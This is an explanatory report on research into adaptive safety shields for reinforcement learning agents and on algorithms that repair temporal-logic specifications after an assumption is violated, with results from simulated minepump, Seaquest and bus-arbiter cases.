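In the simulated mine, water flows in at 0, 0.5 or 2 units per step, and the rate tends to stay the same from one step to the next. Methane has a 25% chance of clearing at each step. During training, high water and methane never occurred together, but in deployment they could. Most of the agents used deep Q-learning (DQN). Each trained for 200,000 steps with ten random seeds, followed by 20 test episodes.

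Georgescu and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with eight alternatives. Two were fixed controllers, one synthesized from the original specification and the other from the repaired one. Three were static shields, which never change: Static 1 and Static 2 each enforce only one guarantee, and the pass-through shield enforces both but lets the agent's action through in a deadlock. The sixth was an agent without a shield. The last two were constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, which train an agent to keep its violations below a limit but never override its actions.

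Success means that a run satisfied the methane guarantee and the weakened high-water guarantee throughout.

| Controller or agent | Training: reward / success | Deployment: reward / success | Overrides in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −850 / 100% | −821 / 0% | – |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −828 / 100% | −1,018 / 100% | – |
| DQN without a shield | −883 / 0% | −672 / 0% | – |
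| DQN with Static 1 | −882 / 0% | −669 / 0% | 1% |
| DQN with Static 2 | −816 / 0% | −814 / 0% | 40% |
| DQN with pass-through shield | −807 / 100% | −747 / 0% | 40% |
| DQN with adaptive shield | −807 / 100% | −765 / 100% | 19% |
| CPO | −845 / 100% | −780 / 1% | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −755 / 100% | −691 / 1% | – |

Only the adaptive shield and the fixed controller for the repaired specification succeeded in deployment. The agent with the adaptive shield scored 253 points more than the fixed controller, which never pumps early.

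The pass-through shield failed every run even though the agent spent 99% of its steps in the winning region, because a single violation makes a run a failure. In a deadlock, the agent chose to pump, so every run satisfied the high-water guarantee but violated the methane guarantee, which is the more dangerous one to violate. The agent's reward was 18 points higher with this shield than with the adaptive shield, a small difference given standard errors of 10 and 7.

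CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had learned to obey the guarantees only in a mine where high water and methane never coincided. Once the two conditions could coincide, both agents failed in 99% of runs.

The paper is inconsistent about which guarantee each single-guarantee shield enforces. Its description of the baselines assigns the methane guarantee to Static 1 and the high-water guarantee to Static 2, but its measurements indicate the opposite. The opposite assignment is more plausible because, with the simulation's probabilities, methane is present in 40% of steps, which matches the override rate of Static 2. Static 1 probably intervened in only 1% of steps because the agent already chose to pump when the water was high.

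The experiment shows that an agent can keep obeying a repaired specification, but it does not test whether the procedure selects the right repair. The researchers measured success against the repair they considered correct. They also did not test an agent with a shield synthesized in advance from the repaired specification, so the results do not separate the effect of adapting at run time from the effect of having a better specification.

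### The Seaquest experiment

The Seaquest experiment includes such a shield. The submarine can hold 64 units of oxygen and dive to a depth of 92, moving 4 units up or down per step. The specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step underwater. In deployment, the rate doubled once the supply fell to 48.

The repair log shows how the procedure responded in one run. It removed the assumption that the rate stays normal at this oxygen level and found that the specification was now unrealizable. It then removed the guarantees to keep rescuing divers at the two deepest levels. A calculation from the specification, which assumes that the faster rate continues once it has started, shows why:

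| Depth of diver | Steps for a return trip | Oxygen at normal rate | Oxygen at double rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 44 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| 68 | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| 92 | 46 | 46 | 92 |

With a full supply of 64 units, the submarine can reach every diver at the normal rate but only the upper two at the double rate. The operator can see from the log exactly which guarantees no longer hold. If the mission was to rescue the deepest divers, the repaired shield still protects the submarine but no longer serves that purpose.

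The agents in this experiment learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), except those trained with the two constrained learning methods. Training took 10 million steps, with five random seeds and 20 test episodes. Success again covers only the oxygen rule.

| Agent | Training: reward / success | Deployment: reward / success |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 142 / 19% | 0 / 0% |
| PPO, shield that considers only oxygen | 377 / 100% | 0.2 / 1% |
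| PPO, shield from original specification | 224 / 100% | 0 / 0% |
| PPO, shield from repaired specification | 262 / 100% | 76 / 100% |
| PPO, adaptive shield | 225 / 100% | 59 / 100% |
| CPO | 20 / 100% | 20 / 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 / 100% | 22 / 100% |

Agents with the two shields that relied on the wrong oxygen rate failed almost every run and spent 29% of their steps outside the winning region, where the submarine is no longer guaranteed to surface in time. Agents with the adaptive shield or the shield repaired in advance succeeded in every run, and Georgescu and colleagues describe both shields' override rates as low. The rewards for these two shields differ by less than the uncertainty (standard errors of 20 and 14).

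CPO and PPO-Lagrangian never ran out of oxygen, but only because they learned very cautious policies that earned little reward. That caution probably left them enough oxygen to cope with the faster rate, whereas in the minepump the change created a situation they had never faced. The adaptive shield's advantage over them is less certain in deployment than in training. It scored 36 points more than PPO-Lagrangian, with a standard error of about 24 for the difference.

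The experiment also avoids the problem of the overflowing tank. Surfacing from the maximum depth takes 23 steps, which use 46 units at the double rate. Since the rate changes when 48 units are left, the submarine can always surface in time. If the rate changed at 40 units, no repair could save a submarine at the bottom. The perfect success rate therefore applies to a violation that the monitor detects early enough.

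### The arbiter and the locked bus

The minepump repair weakened one guarantee because no pump setting could satisfy both. A repair procedure can also give up a guarantee unnecessarily. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel show this with an arbiter that controls access to a bus shared by two masters. The inputs r1 and r2 are requests, the outputs g1 and g2 grant access, and the input a is on when the bus is unlocked.

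```
Answer master 1:   G(r1 → F g1)
Answer master 2:   G(r2 → F g2)
Respect the lock:  G(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2))
One at a time:     G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2)
Assumption:        G a
```

Suppose the environment locks the bus in the first step, violating the assumption that the bus is never locked. The procedure by Buckworth and colleagues then replaces both this assumption and the guarantee to respect the lock with "true". This makes the specification realizable, but the arbiter now ignores the lock, even though it can still observe it.

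The repair could have kept all four guarantees. The observation shows only that the bus can be locked, not that it can stay locked forever. Weakening the assumption G a to GF a is enough, because the arbiter can then wait until the bus is unlocked before answering the requests. The earlier procedure could not find this repair because it never turned an "always" assumption into an "infinitely often" one. It also stopped at the first realizable specification it found.

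Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel therefore search a larger set of candidates. Their algorithm can weaken a formula in three ways:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition to the "if" part | G(highwater → X pump) | G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump) |
| Add an alternative to the "then" part | G a | G(a ∨ (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)) |
| Require the result eventually instead of at once | G a | GF a |

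The assumption in the second row is equivalent to the researchers' other suggested replacement for G a, which the arbiter itself can make false.

The algorithm first weakens only the assumptions. If any resulting specification is realizable, it keeps the guarantees unchanged. Otherwise, it takes plays from counterstrategies and weakens the guarantees that these plays violate, exploring many combinations in parallel instead of stopping at the first success. The search always ends because a finite set of Boolean variables allows only finitely many conditions with different meanings.

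### Which repair to prefer

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel compare repairs by implication. Of two repairs with equivalent assumptions, they prefer the one with stronger guarantees, because it keeps more of the original specification. If neither repair's guarantees imply the other's, as with the two single-guarantee repairs of the minepump, the algorithm keeps both and leaves the choice to people who know what the formulas mean.

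If the guarantees are equivalent, the researchers prefer the stronger assumptions. This reverses the usual preference for the weakest sufficient assumption. They argue that one observed violation gives little information about the environment, and that weakening an assumption too far in the wrong direction can make a later repair harder.

Their example has two inputs, a and b, and one output, c. The original assumption is G a. The guarantees require c to be on infinitely often, and they also fix its value in many steps:

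- c is on whenever a is on.
- c is on whenever b has been on for two steps in a row.
- c is off whenever a is off and b is off now or was off in the previous step.

Suppose the environment turns a off while b is on. The assumptions G(a ∨ b) and GF a both allow this, and either is sufficient for all the guarantees. (The paper prints a trace in which b is off too, which G(a ∨ b) would not allow.) If the algorithm keeps only G(a ∨ b), this assumption fails when the environment later turns both inputs off. Weakening it to GF(a ∨ b) makes the specification unrealizable, because the environment can keep a off and turn b on in every second step, so that c is never on.

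The algorithm avoids this by combining the assumptions of all preferred repairs. If it had kept both G(a ∨ b) and GF a, only G(a ∨ b) would have failed, and GF a would still have been sufficient. The combined assumptions can't contradict each other if the original assumptions were satisfiable, because the original assumptions imply all of them.

The example is a good argument for remembering alternatives, but a weaker one for strong assumptions in general. The problem arises only if each repair starts from the previous one. An algorithm that returned to the original specification with both observed traces could also find GF a. The environment is also more likely to break strong assumptions, and the guarantees may then fail until the next repair is complete. Preferring strong assumptions makes most sense when repairs are fast and violations do little immediate harm. A shield that nobody will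 repair after deployment needs assumptions that are as weak as possible.

### Results on five specifications

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel tested their algorithm on five specifications, each with one observed violation. The baseline removed the broken assumptions and, if necessary, a minimal hitting set of guarantees. The table shows how many candidates the new algorithm examined, how many realizable ones differed in meaning, and how many of those remained after it applied the preferences.

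| Specification | Candidates: unrealizable / realizable | Different in meaning | Preferred | Baseline keeps all guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0 / 21 | 17 | 11 | Yes |
| Traffic Updated | 0 / 21 | 17 | 10 | Yes |
| Traffic Single | 9 / 3 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Arbiter | 285 / 546 | 308 | 6 | No |
| Minepump | 809 / 3,762 | 1,218 | 17 | No |

In each case, the algorithm merged the preferred candidates into a single repair, which ranked above every baseline repair. For the arbiter and Traffic Single, the merged repair kept all the guarantees, while the baseline had to drop some. However, the arbiter is not an independent test, because the researchers added the change from "always" to "infinitely often" while studying that specification.

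For the lift and Traffic Updated, the baseline also kept all the guarantees. The new repairs ranked higher only because they assumed more about the environment. By the usual standard, which favours weaker assumptions, the baseline would have ranked higher in both cases.

The minepump result is unclear because two parts of the paper seem to conflict. According to the comparison of the specifications, the learned repair kept the original guarantees, but according to the discussion of the search, the minepump was the only case in which preferred repairs had to weaken guarantees. In the observed step, high water and methane occur together, and this version of the specification requires the pump to respond in the same step, so no pump setting satisfies both guarantees. The original guarantees could be realizable only if the new assumptions let the controller either prevent such steps or win by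 making an assumption fail. A repair that requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane would avoid this difficulty. Of the two baseline repairs, however, it would rank above only the one that keeps the methane guarantee, because its guarantees are incomparable with those of the other, which keeps the full high-water guarantee.

The search is too slow for an agent that must wait for the result. For the minepump, which has only three Boolean variables, the algorithm examined 4,571 candidates. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel therefore recommend it for situations without strict time limits. Designers can use it before deployment to anticipate likely violations and compute repairs, so the system only has to switch to a prepared specification. For unforeseen violations, they suggest developing heuristics that direct the search to the most important guarantees first, which would require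 the people responsible for the system to rank the guarantees in advance.
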